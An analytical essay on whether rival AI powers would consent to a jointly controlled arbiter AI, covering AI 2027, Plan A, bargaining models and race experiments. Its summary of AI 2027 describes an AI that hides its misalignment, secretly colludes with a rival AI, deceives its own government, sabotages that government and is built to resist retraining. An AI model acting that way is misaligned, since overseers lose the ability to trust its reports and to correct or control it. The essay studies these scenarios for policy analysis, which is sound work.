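# Why a leading AI developer or state would consent to a jointly controlled arbiter AI

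## What is a jointly controlled arbiter AI, and what would the leader give up?

An arbiter AI is an AI system that rival AI developers or states build and control together and give the power to enforce an agreement among them, against any one of them if necessary. Nobody has built one. The idea appears in scenarios and policy proposals, mostly under other names. It responds to the fear that the first company or country to build AI systems far more capable than people could dictate terms to everyone else.

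The leader in that competition is the developer or state that is ahead, or believes it is, and the followers are rivals close enough behind to matter. Dominance, which much of the literature calls a decisive strategic advantage, is a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all others. In *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), American defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI might be enough to leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" in cyberwarfare. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to reach dominance first, sacrificing some safety to do so.

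A follower that fears this outcome could ask the leader to promise restraint, but such a promise is hard to believe. Suppose a baker is thinking of teaching an apprentice all her recipes. Both would gain, since she needs the help and he needs the trade. But once he knows the recipes, he could open a shop across the street, and the better he gets, the more he would earn by doing so. Even if he sincerely promises not to, she has little reason to rely on it, because by then he will be a trained baker with nothing left to learn from her. So she doesn't teach him, and both lose. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides want fails because one of them will later be able, and tempted, to break it.

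The leader in an AI race can promise now to share the benefits later, or to leave its rivals' governments alone, but by the time it had to keep its word, nobody could force it to. Followers' promises have the same flaw when they expect to overtake the leader. Private parties can sign a contract that a court will enforce, but no court can enforce such a contract against the United States or China. An arbiter AI would fill this gap because it would have the power to enforce agreements itself. For a leader, consenting means agreeing to build the arbiter and give it that power. Defecting means breaking the agreement after signing, openly or in secret.

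### Consensus-1

The fullest published depiction of an arbiter AI is in one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, released in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In that ending, OpenBrain's overseers vote 6–4 to slow down after signs that their best system is working against them, and they rebuild it along safer lines.

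The American side then passes up a deal twice. In December 2027 the two companies' systems are about equally capable, but OpenBrain has five times the computing power, and China, afraid that the gap will become insurmountable, wants a mutual slowdown. There is a rough technical plan for one, in which each country would register its AI chips with the other and let tamper-resistant devices report what the chips are doing. But neither government is convinced that the devices would stop the other from cheating, and neither wants to look as if it is giving in, so they make no deal. By February 2028 OpenBrain's system speeds up AI research 200-fold and DeepCent's 150-fold. The president asks the American system for advice and gets three options. He can hold back and let China overtake. He can race until the United States is able to crush China militarily or subvert it from within, at the risk of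 a war that might go nuclear. Or he can make a compromise that gives each side most of what it wants. He chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose", because he thinks that China may not fight and that, if it does, there will probably be time for a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons.

In July the AIs settle the matter among themselves. Without telling its government, DeepCent-2, the Chinese system, contacts Safer-4, the American one. It admits, in a way it can later deny, that it is misaligned, meaning that it doesn't have the goals its developers intended, and that it cares nothing for China. It wants computing power and resources to keep doing research tasks for ever. The two agree that Safer-4, whose side is stronger, will get the property rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues add that the AIs reach the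 exact split through something closer to a game-theoretic calculation than a negotiation. DeepCent-2 has little interest in Earth, and for an extra few per cent it will also accept the overthrow of the Chinese government.

The two countries' AIs do not trust each other, so they design a third, Consensus-1, whose one duty is to enforce the treaty. That duty takes priority over any later order or attempt to retrain it. The two AIs also design hardware that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries agree to replace their chips with it, checking on each other through ordinary international monitoring. Chip factories switch to making the new tamper-evident chips. The two sides upgrade their data centres in step, so that neither can gain by backing out halfway. The most important chips can be replaced first, so that a country would lose a lot by defecting even early on. The inspectors need not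 find every chip, because once a large majority of the chips in both countries run the new AI, so much of each country's power is committed to the treaty that attacking the other would mean, in the scenario's phrase, "winning a tough civil war first".

The two governments exercise joint control by drafting the treaty and inspecting each other's chips. After installation, neither government gives Consensus-1 orders, and apparently they could not reprogram it even together. An arbiter AI could instead remain under joint command, with each party holding one of two keys, and the parties could amend it by agreement. This would make it easier to correct but also easier to corrupt.

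The scenario is a lopsided model of how a leader comes to consent. The public treaty is a decoy, and the machinery that enforces it also secretly enforces the real bargain. Safer-4 reports the whole discussion accurately to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the peace treaty. The leader therefore signs with full knowledge, on terms that no loyal Chinese negotiator would have offered. The hidden clause takes effect around 2030, when protests break out in China, the government's own AI systems sabotage its efforts to suppress them, and a bloodless coup leads to elections. Countries then join a world government with United Nations branding and "obvious U.S. control". The leader ends up with something close to the dominance it had supposedly traded away. The scenario attributes the White House's change of mind between February and July to the AIs' persuasive case that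 the treaty can be verified, unease about the pace of events, and a public that wants a deal. It does not show the president weighing what he would lose.

Two notes in *AI 2027* describe the scenario as a forecast, not a recommendation. The team first wrote the ending in which the race continues, because it seemed most plausible. They then wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point. They endorse slowing down over racing, but they do not endorse many of the other choices, and they consider the slowdown ending's technical assumptions about making AI safe optimistic.

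### Plan A and the handover of 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled Plan A, which sets out what the group thinks should happen. In the plan, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its call for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. According to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, four of the plan's six named authors also wrote *AI 2027*.

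Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, contributed some of the writing without taking a credit. He described the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that he marks as his own opinion. In his account, the two countries first take joint charge of the supply of AI chips and move nearly all existing chips into data centres that both can audit. They then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same rate and at the same time. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems on the level of the best human minds and spend about ten years using them, under heavy guard, to work out how to make AI trustworthy.

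The arbiter comes last, around 2040, once everyone is very certain that the AIs share the aims people meant to give them. Governments then hand over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". With nuclear weapons, for example, the American president and the Chinese leader still make day-to-day decisions (the "policy layer"), but an AI controls the missiles and refuses if someone stages a coup and tries to launch them. The argument for going this far is that the remaining dangers (a collapse of the deal, cheating, nuclear war) all come from people misusing powers they still hold.

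This differs from Consensus-1, a single jointly built system, in more than its date. Alexander expects each country either to put its own values into its AIs or to leave that to companies and individuals, and he expects the AIs to resolve the conflicts by bargaining among themselves. The sovereignty layer would then belong to a settlement between many AIs. Whether that counts as one arbiter or several seems to me less important than the fact that no government could overrule it.

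Until the handover, humans enforce the deal, and Plan A's method is unusual. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an unofficial digest that quotes the plan, China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its new ones in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the rival's forces. If the deal dissolves, each side would destroy its own machines before the other could seize them. A party can therefore still leave the deal during the 2030s, but it would lose most of its computing power.

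The same summary describes the handover as by far the most speculative part of the plan and notes that the scenario confines it to an epilogue. A larger gap is that the group worked hard on why China would sign but assumed that the leader would. Alexander acknowledges that America is wise and foresighted in this story "by narrative fiat", while other countries have to behave believably.

### Treaty-following AI

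A milder idea leaves each state with its own AI. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, proposes agents that loyally follow their government's instructions but refuse to breach a designated treaty. An agent here is an AI system that can carry out an instruction in ordinary language on its own over many steps. The treaty text sets fixed limits on which goals the agent may accept and how it may pursue them. States might agree, for instance, that their agents will not attack one another's critical infrastructure, support coups, or carry out AI research so fast that nobody can control it.

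The article presents such an AI as a commitment mechanism. A government that leads in AI may promise to share the future benefits, but the others need some way to hold it to that promise years later. Monitoring how each state instructs its agents may reveal secrets that no state wants to reveal, and agents may look for loopholes, whether or not they are ordered to. An agent that refuses to break the treaty would reduce the burden on inspectors, provided the other side can verify that it is built that way.

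Disputes over the treaty's meaning would remain. The article considers having agents apply the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or having the treaty set up special rules with its own arbitral body. It also argues that the law should attribute the agents' acts to the state that deploys them, so governments would keep legal responsibility. They would also keep most of the power. A treaty-following agent can refuse its own government but has no authority over other governments, and the state that trained it could presumably train a replacement without the restriction. Consensus-1 rules this out, because its duty takes priority over retraining and the hardware will run nothing else.

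### What the leader hands over, and what comes back

By consenting, the leader would most obviously give up its chance of dominance. Under Plan A, this loss would begin well before any arbiter takes over, because frontier companies must share their algorithms with one another and give access to their models, which removes the leader's technical secrets. A country could also reach dominance through faster growth, without any single breakthrough. In Alexander's example, if America's economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the ratio between them would be multiplied by 2.5/2, or 1.25, each year, and after ten years America would be about nine times larger than it would have been at equal growth. Plan A therefore confines AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties watch, so the leader gives up the chance to gain dominance through compounding growth as well as through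 a breakthrough.

The leader also loses freedom to act, including in ways it might later want to. The terms bind later governments in circumstances the drafters did not foresee. Under Consensus-1, a later president who believed, perhaps rightly, that a strike was justified would find the country's own chips committed against it. Treaty-following agents impose a similar restraint but take away less freedom, because a government can still act through people or through agents it has not restricted.

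The leader would also give up the power to leave. Ordinary arms control treaties let states withdraw, which is one reason states sign them and one reason the treaties end. Alexander cites New START, the American–Russian nuclear treaty, which was suspended in 2023 over Ukraine and expired in 2026. An arbiter AI would remove the option to withdraw, and the follower makes its own concessions in exchange for this. The leader's promise becomes believable once the leader can no longer break it. If the leader kept a way out, the deal would be an ordinary treaty, which its rivals already have reason to distrust.

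In return, the leader gets a share of the future that does not depend on anyone's goodwill. Its rivals, like the leader, can no longer leave the agreement, which protects the leader if a follower later steals its technology or overtakes it. The leader also avoids the war that the president in *AI 2027* was prepared to risk, and it gets more time to make AI safe, which in Plan A means a decade instead of a year or so.

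The arrangement is worth having only if the arbiter AI applies the terms as the parties meant them, and a leader that has given up the power to leave has no remedy if the arbiter misapplies them. A member of the Plan A team, replying to a critic in the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, agreed that making AIs philosophically competent enough for the handover may be very difficult, and wished the group had thought about the problem more carefully.

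## When is a guaranteed share worth more than a chance at dominance?

A leader that consents gives up a chance at nearly everything for a share that the arbiter AI guarantees. Whether this is a good trade depends on four numbers: the leader's chance of winning the race (p), the chance that racing ends in disaster for all (d), the chance that the arbiter AI fails (f), and the leader's share under the arbiter (s), as a fraction of everything the parties are competing for.

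### The break-even share

Suppose that the loser of a race gets nothing, and that a disaster leaves nothing for anyone. A leader that races gets the whole prize only if the race avoids disaster, which has probability 1−d, and the leader then wins, which has probability p. Racing is therefore worth p(1−d) to the leader. Under the arbiter AI the leader gets its share unless the arbiter fails, so consenting is worth s(1−f). The break-even share makes the two amounts equal:

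s = p(1−d)/(1−f)

Suppose a leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning a race that carries a 20 per cent chance of disaster, while an arbiter AI has a 10 per cent chance of failure. Racing is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the leader, so it needs a share of at least 0.64/0.9, or about 0.71, to accept the arbiter. The follower has a 20 per cent chance of winning, so racing is worth 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to it, and it needs a share of about 0.18. That leaves at most 0.82 for the leader, so the bargaining range for the leader's share is 0.71 to 0.82. A 75–25 split would improve the leader's prospects from 0.64 to 0.675 and the follower's from 0.16 to 0.225. These figures only illustrate the method, since nobody can yet estimate any of these probabilities well.

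Some division will suit both parties only if their break-even shares add up to no more than 1. The follower's break-even share is (1−p)(1−d)/(1−f). Since p and 1−p sum to 1, the two shares sum to (1−d)/(1−f), which is no more than 1 exactly when the arbiter's danger, f, is no larger than the race's danger, d. If the race's danger in the example fell to 5 per cent while the arbiter's stayed at 10, the leader would need 0.84 and the follower 0.21, which add up to more than 1.

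The leader's chance of winning has dropped out of the condition. It affects only where the bargaining range lies, as these figures show for d = 0.2 and f = 0.1:

| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader accepts | Largest leader's share the follower accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 1 |

So a big lead is not in itself a reason to refuse. A leader with a 95 per cent chance of winning should ask for a larger share than one with an 80 per cent chance, but the range of shares both sides would accept is just as wide. Even a leader certain of beating its rival would accept 89 per cent of the prize, because the race has a one in five chance of destroying it. On these assumptions, consent depends on whether the arbiter AI is safer than the race. The proof requires both sides to agree on p and to value shares in proportion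 to their size, so that half the prize is worth half as much as all of it.

Some of the other assumptions matter less than they seem to. If the winner of a race would leave the loser a tenth of the prize, the leader's break-even share falls to 0.66 and the follower's rises to 0.23, but the range stays as wide as before. If a disaster is worse than defeat, the range widens. For example, if a disaster and a failure of the arbiter are each as bad as victory is good, the leader would accept any share above 0.60 and the follower would let the leader have up to 0.93. The condition that f must not exceed d holds in both cases.

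The kind of failure f measures matters much more. In the model, the arbiter's failure is final and both parties lose everything. If the arbiter merely broke down and left them to race as they would have without it, the leader would have lost little by trying it. The leader's break-even share would be 0.64 however likely the breakdown was, and a deal would exist whenever racing carried any danger. A leader therefore has good reason to want an arbiter that fails harmlessly. But if either party could make the arbiter fail on purpose, that party could leave the arrangement at will, which the arrangement is meant to prevent.

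### Fearon's bargaining range

Fearon (1995) derived a version of this result in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, which examines why states fight when both could avoid the costs by agreeing beforehand on whatever the war would settle. In his model, two states dispute a territory, A wins a war with probability p, and the war costs the two sides cA and cB. War is worth p − cA to A, and any peaceful division that gives A between p − cA and p + cB is better for both than war.

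"Rationalist Explanations for War", by James Fearon, gives the example of two players dividing $100. Either can force a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

In an AI race, the danger that racing adds corresponds to the cost of war. With the figures above, it destroys about 0.11 of the prize compared with what the arbiter would deliver. The leader bears four-fifths of that loss, or 0.09, because it has four-fifths of the chance of winning, and the follower bears the other 0.02. Both sides would therefore accept any share for the leader between 0.71 (0.8 − 0.09) and 0.82 (0.8 + 0.02). The leader's chance of winning always falls in this range when the arbiter is safer than the race. Parties with no other rule in mind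 could divide the future in proportion to their chances, and each would gain an eighth compared with racing.

Fearon's result holds only if the issue is divisible, and dominance may not be, since two parties can't both impose their will on each other. Fearon thinks true indivisibility is rare. States can link one issue to another, pay each other or, as a last resort, draw lots. Mafia families have apparently drawn lots to allocate construction contracts without a war. An arbiter AI could hold such a lottery. If it gave the leader an 80 per cent chance of winning everything, it would be worth 0.72 to the leader, compared with 0.64 for racing. Fearon concedes that such devices often fail for political reasons. France and Prussia went to war after a quarrel over which prince should have the Spanish throne, and he supposes that nobody suggested letting the two candidates take turns. It's also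 hard to imagine a president agreeing to decide the country's future by lottery.

If deals that both sides prefer nearly always exist, something must stop rational states from reaching them. One obstacle is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and gains by bluffing. The other obstacle is the commitment problem, which Fearon illustrates with two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a gunfight. Each is tempted to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because whoever is shot cannot retaliate later.

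Fearon describes the temptation as a first-strike advantage. If A is more likely to win when it attacks first than when B does, each side must get more from peace to resist attacking, so the range of shares both would accept shrinks. It disappears when the difference between A's two chances of winning exceeds the combined cost of war. The AI equivalent is a head start gained by secretly breaking a pact. Suppose the leader and the follower sign a pact with no arbiter, and that honouring it carries no danger. The leader's chance of winning would be 0.95 if it broke the pact first and 0.6 if the follower did. With d still at 0.2, the leader will keep the pact only for a share of at least 0.76, and the follower only for at least 0.32. These shares add up to 1.08, more than the whole, so no such pact can hold. An arbiter that blocked head starts would restore the range of 0.71 to 0.82, but it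 would have its own 10 per cent chance of failure.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

How much a leader needs an enforcer therefore depends on how tempting it would be to cheat. Writers on the AI race disagree about this, usually over whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. In a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and races only if it expects the other to race.

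*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory tests for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas. In its scenario about autonomous weapons, each country does best by accelerating while its rival keeps to the limits, and worst by keeping to the limits while its rival accelerates. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly argued in 2024 that an arms control agreement would be extremely unstable around the arrival of superintelligence, because "breakout" would be too easy.

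A philosophy teacher's 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, quotes and disagrees with Aschenbrenner. In the essay's simplest model, nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence. A side that builds it alone loses control with probability q and suffers D, and otherwise gains W. If the other side holds back, building is therefore better than holding back only if (1−q)W is greater than qD, that is, if q is below W/(W+D). The race is a prisoner's dilemma if q is below that threshold and a stag hunt if q is above it. The threshold is 50 per cent if losing control is as bad as keeping it is good, and 10 per cent if losing control is nine times as bad. Some heads of AI companies have publicly put the chance of doom above 10 per cent.

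The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose, because that gives a side a reason to build only if its rival is building. The argument depends on the ratio of D to W, and one reader objected that the people in charge might value winning very highly because it could bring them an end to ageing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also conclude that the race is a stag hunt. In their payoff table, each side gets 5 if neither races. If only one side races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets a payoff between 0 and 3.

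The 2026 essay's stag hunt assumes that each side is equally likely to win if both race, but the essay notes that a favoured side may prefer a race to a mutual pause when the risk of doom is low. If a leader had an 80 per cent chance of winning and considered doom as bad as victory is good, it would prefer the race whenever the risk of doom was below 37.5 per cent. An arbiter AI could compensate such a leader for its lead by giving it a larger share, which a pause would not do.

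*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models two states, one of which may start with a lead. Each chooses to pause or to race, with racing carrying a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. The size of the lead, the value of winning and the cost of losing control determine which of four "worlds" results. Both states may pause, both may race, both may prefer to pause if they can trust each other, or the leader may pause while the follower races.

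I applied their formulas to a case where the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, the winner takes everything and there is little doubt about the technology. If the follower paused, the leader would pause too, as long as it thought losing control at least 4 per cent as bad as winning is good. The follower would race against a paused leader unless it thought losing control about three times as bad as winning is good, because racing alone would raise its chance of winning from 20 to 53 per cent. Over most of the range between those two values, the leader races only because it knows the follower will, so an enforcer able to hold the follower back would be enough to make the leader pause.

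However, this result doesn't carry over directly to an arbiter AI. In the model, a mutual pause leaves the leader's 80 per cent chance of eventual supremacy intact. Consenting to an arbiter would remove that chance, so the leader would want a share in exchange.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how secrecy can turn a stag hunt between AI developers into something like a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace, and the danger grows as the more advanced firm's AI gets further ahead of safety research. When danger is low, both firms earn more by racing together than by keeping pace with safety research, so there is no restraint to enforce. When it is high, racing flat out is no longer stable. In between, a race and a joint slowdown are both stable, as in a stag hunt. But if firms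 can hide their internal models for long enough before deploying them, the joint slowdown collapses in this middle range, because each firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Both would still rather slow down together, but neither can rely on the other to do so.

In a stag hunt, as the 2026 essay points out, a treaty strictly needs no enforcement once each side is sure that the other will comply. The difficulty is making them sure, though Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states would fail at this if coordination were their only problem. A leader in a stag hunt could ask for inspections and keep its power to act. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections would only reveal a rival's cheating, and somebody would still have to stop it. The case for an arbiter AI is therefore strongest when AI is dangerous enough for both sides to want a deal but safe enough, or easy enough to hide,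 for each to be tempted to break it. A pause that relied on shared fear would also weaken as safety research succeeded, because each side would be tempted to cheat again once q fell below the crossover.

### AIs that find the deal

Even where a bargaining range exists, people may fail to find a deal within it or to build an enforcer they trust. *Freeing Thucydides*, a short 2026 essay that its author labels speculative, proposes leaving both jobs to very capable AIs. The title refers to the Thucydides trap, in which a declining power fights a rising one because the rising power can't guarantee how it will act once it is stronger. The author credits the idea that AI could end such traps to Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher.

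In the essay, one actor may outgrow the others and dominate them. If none does and the outcome of competition stays uncertain, all of them do better to trade military power for whatever they can get by bargaining. To make the bargain enforceable, AIs could inspect each other's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), hold weights in joint custody, or jointly train a successor to enforce the terms, much as the two countries' AIs do in *AI 2027*. The essay acknowledges that inspecting weights does not reveal how a model will behave, and that one side could subtly sabotage a jointly trained successor. It argues that the parties can tolerate some doubt because the deal only has to be better than the alternative, which is the condition that f must not exceed d.

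The essay makes one exception, for parties that value each other's losses for their own sake. If each side counts its rival's gain as a loss to itself half as large, the range in the example shrinks from 11 points to under 4, running from about 0.75 to 0.79. If each counts the rival's gain as an equal loss, the range vanishes, because the two sides' payoffs then sum to zero however they divide the prize, and also after a disaster. The essay calls such preferences "fairly contrived", which may be true of pure spite, but a milder version is ordinary in politics. Roussel and colleagues list position in the international system among the main things that states want, and a state can improve its position by setting a rival back.

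One reader of the essay objected that higher stakes might make uncertainty intolerable and lead to war before anyone reached a deal. The essay acknowledges that building and verifying the arrangement could be slow, and that one actor might gain a decisive advantage in the meantime. Its argument works only if AIs that can construct such a deal, and that leaders trust, exist before any country becomes dominant. The essay offers reasons to hope for that order of events but no evidence for it.

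### Limits of the calculation

The calculation assumes a single choice between racing and signing. A real leader could race for another year and negotiate later from a stronger position, and the balance of power could shift after signing. A party could also choose to attack. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* describes how a state whose rival is about to build a superweapon may want to strike at once, even if a payment and a promise would leave both better off.

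The parties may also disagree about how likely disaster is. Suppose the follower still puts the chance at 20 per cent, but the leader trusts its own safety work and puts it at 5 per cent. The leader wants a share of at least 0.84 and the follower will concede no more than 0.82, so they cannot reach a deal. They could if the leader's estimate were 7.5 per cent or higher. The leader's confidence in its own safety work therefore matters as much as the arbiter's design.

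With more than two parties, the algebra still works because their chances of winning still sum to 1. But each additional racer may make the race more dangerous, and each has to consent. Roussel and colleagues also point out that countries don't decide as single minds. An American administration competes in domestic politics on a four-year election cycle, and its short-term interest may conflict with the country's long-term one.

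Even when a bargaining range exists, the parties still have to choose a division within it. In the example, 11 per cent of the future is in dispute, and each side has an incentive to bluff for a larger share. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argued that the obstacles to agreement Fearon had identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Two AI powers with a clear bargaining range and good reasons to bluff might sign an agreement or might race, and the model can't predict which.

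AI could make this bargaining more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that advanced AI might let countries make binding commitments, which they could use for coercive diplomacy as well as cooperation. A leader that could irrevocably commit to race unless it got 82 per cent would leave the follower almost none of the gains from a deal. The follower could likewise commit to race unless it got nearly all of those gains, and if both committed before hearing from the other, they would race.

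## Do leaders prefer a sure share to a gamble on everything?

The calculation so far treats half the prize as worth half as much as all of it, but few people value large stakes that way. Offered £1 million for certain or a coin toss for £2 million, most people would take the certain million, because the first million would change their lives more than the second. Economists call this risk aversion, a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average. They represent it with a value function, which gives the worth of each amount and rises steeply at first, then flattens.

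The square root is a simple curve of this kind. A party that values a share at its square root counts the whole prize as 1, half of it as 0.71 and a quarter as 0.5. It would be equally happy with a guaranteed quarter of the prize and a 50% chance of all of it.

In the running example (p = 0.8, d = 0.2 and f = 0.1), racing is still worth 0.64 to the leader, because a race ends with everything or nothing and the square root leaves 1 and 0 unchanged. A guaranteed share s is now worth 0.9 × √s, which equals 0.64 when √s is 0.71, so the leader's break-even share falls from 0.71 to 0.51. The follower breaks even when √s is 0.16/0.9, or 0.18, so its break-even share falls from 0.18 to 0.03. Both sides would now accept any share for the leader between 0.51 and 0.97. If only the leader were risk-averse, the range would still run from 0.51 to 0.82.

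A deal now exists even when the arbiter AI is as likely to fail as the race is to end in disaster. In that case the break-even shares are p² for the leader and (1−p)² for the follower, or 0.64 and 0.04, which leaves almost a third of the prize to bargain over. The arbiter can even be the more dangerous option. A deal exists whenever

1−f ≥ (1−d) × √(p² + (1−p)²)

which in the example allows the arbiter a 34 per cent chance of failure against the race's 20 per cent chance of disaster. With proportional values the leader's chance of winning dropped out of the condition, but here it matters. The table keeps d at 0.2 and, for the shares, f at 0.1.

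| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader accepts | Largest leader's share the follower accepts | Highest arbiter failure rate that allows a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 0.71 | almost 1 | 24% |
| 1 | 0.79 | 1 | 20% |

Risk aversion therefore strengthens the case for a deal most when the race is close. A leader that is certain to beat its rival risks only disaster, so even a very cautious leader will not accept an arbiter more dangerous than the race. The square root is also only an assumption, since nobody has measured how a president or a chief executive values shares of the future. Research on how such people take smaller risks gives some indirect evidence.

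### Gains, losses and the starting point

According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. People tend to be cautious with gains but to gamble when trying to avoid a loss, like a casino visitor who is £100 down and stakes another £100 to get even.

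The same leader could therefore be cautious or reckless, depending on what it thinks it already has. If it counts every share as a gain from nothing, the square-root calculation applies and it accepts 0.51. If it has come to regard dominance as its own, a share s feels like a loss of 1−s, which it weighs at √(1−s). Racing brings a 36 per cent chance of losing everything, a weighted loss of 0.36. The arbiter brings a 10 per cent chance of losing everything and a 90 per cent chance of the smaller loss, a weighted loss of 0.1 + 0.9√(1−s). The two are equal when s is about 0.92. With the same odds and the same curve, the leader now wants 0.92 instead of 0.51, but a follower that values shares in proportion would concede only 0.82.

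Elected politicians respond to this kind of framing. In the standard test, researchers describe a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. Most people choose a programme that saves 200 people for certain over one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When researchers describe the same programmes as 400 certain deaths and a two-in-three chance that all 600 die, most people gamble. Sheffer and Loewen, in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, gave a modified version to 440 local politicians across the United States and found that the wording changed their preferences about risk.

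Studies disagree about whether politicians are more or less prone than other people to common errors of choice. In experiments with incumbents in Belgium, Canada and Israel, *Nonrepresentative Representatives* found them at least as prone to these errors as non-politicians. They were also more inclined to persist with a project after sinking costs into it, and more attached to whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. According to Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren’t Better Decision Makers*, the wording of one choice problem had a larger effect on Canadian MPs than on 515 Canadian citizens. But *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?* (2017) found that members of parliament departed from standard expected-value reasoning as prospect theory predicts, though somewhat less than other people. *How politicians make decisions under risk* similarly found politicians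 less risk-averse than students over gains, and less drawn to gambles over losses.

For an arbiter AI, the direction of the effect matters more than its size. Advisers could describe the same terms as a guaranteed future or as giving up a lead, and the second description would make a gamble more attractive. Money already spent on the race could also make the gamble more attractive, as could attachment to the status quo while racing is the existing policy. The 2017 study also found that politicians' reference points depended more on votes than on policy, so an elected leader might judge the deal against their standing with voters before considering any share of the future.

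### Playing the AI race for money

Prospect theory suggests that the side that is behind will take larger gambles. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, report something similar from a game that 340 people completed online. Each player ran a company in a technological race against one other player. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company that went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

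The winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this was 10, 60 or 90 per cent if it had chosen Unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower if it had chosen Unsafe less often.

Players still chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time under the lowest ceiling and 56 per cent under each of the other two. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would choose Unsafe less often under a 90 per cent ceiling than under a 60 per cent one, but they did not. They had also predicted that people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe, but found no such effect.

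The payoffs help to explain why. Over nine rounds, the expected length of the race, two players who always chose Safe would tie and earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe under the 90 per cent ceiling would average 6.8. But a player who chose Unsafe just once against a rival who never did would win the whole prize with a 10 per cent chance of a setback, and would average about 99 points. Even a player with the square-root curve would prefer that to the safe tie. Choices in the game therefore depend on trust in a rival at least as much as on appetite for risk, as in the earlier pact without an arbiter, where each side gains by breaking the agreement first. The most robust predictor of an Unsafe choice was an Unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round.

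The result in the paper's title is weaker, and comes from an exploratory analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han ran after their registered predictions failed. Players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe if both sides had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this effect was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler version, the effect was weak and in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their estimates show only associations, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

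A game with a maximum bonus of £5 tells us little about states. Almost nobody's value curve bends noticeably over a few pounds, so the failure of measured risk attitudes to predict play is weak evidence about how a president would weigh a nation's future. The setback also hit only the winner and left the loser's earnings intact, whereas an AI disaster could destroy both sides. Players could not sign enforceable agreements, so nobody had the chance to turn down a guaranteed share. The finding most likely to carry over is that people respond to a rival's recklessness with their own, although governments have advisers and more time than the two minutes players had for each decision. Fernández Domingos and Han also note that earlier contest experiments found more risk-taking when the chance of winning was low and when the winner took more of the prize, and an AI race for dominance is nearly winner-take-all.

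### Language models in the same race

Leaders may also consult AI systems about such a choice, as the president does in *AI 2027*. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven language models on the same game. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, which was close to the 56 per cent for people. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. Each model's play also varied less than people's.

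Some models responded to the danger far more than people did. Pham and colleagues reconstructed an evolutionary model of the game, in which successful strategies spread through a population. It predicts Unsafe play about 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time under the three ceilings, from lowest to highest. Claude Opus 5 also chose Unsafe almost always under the low ceiling and almost never under the high one, while the human rate fell by only eight points.

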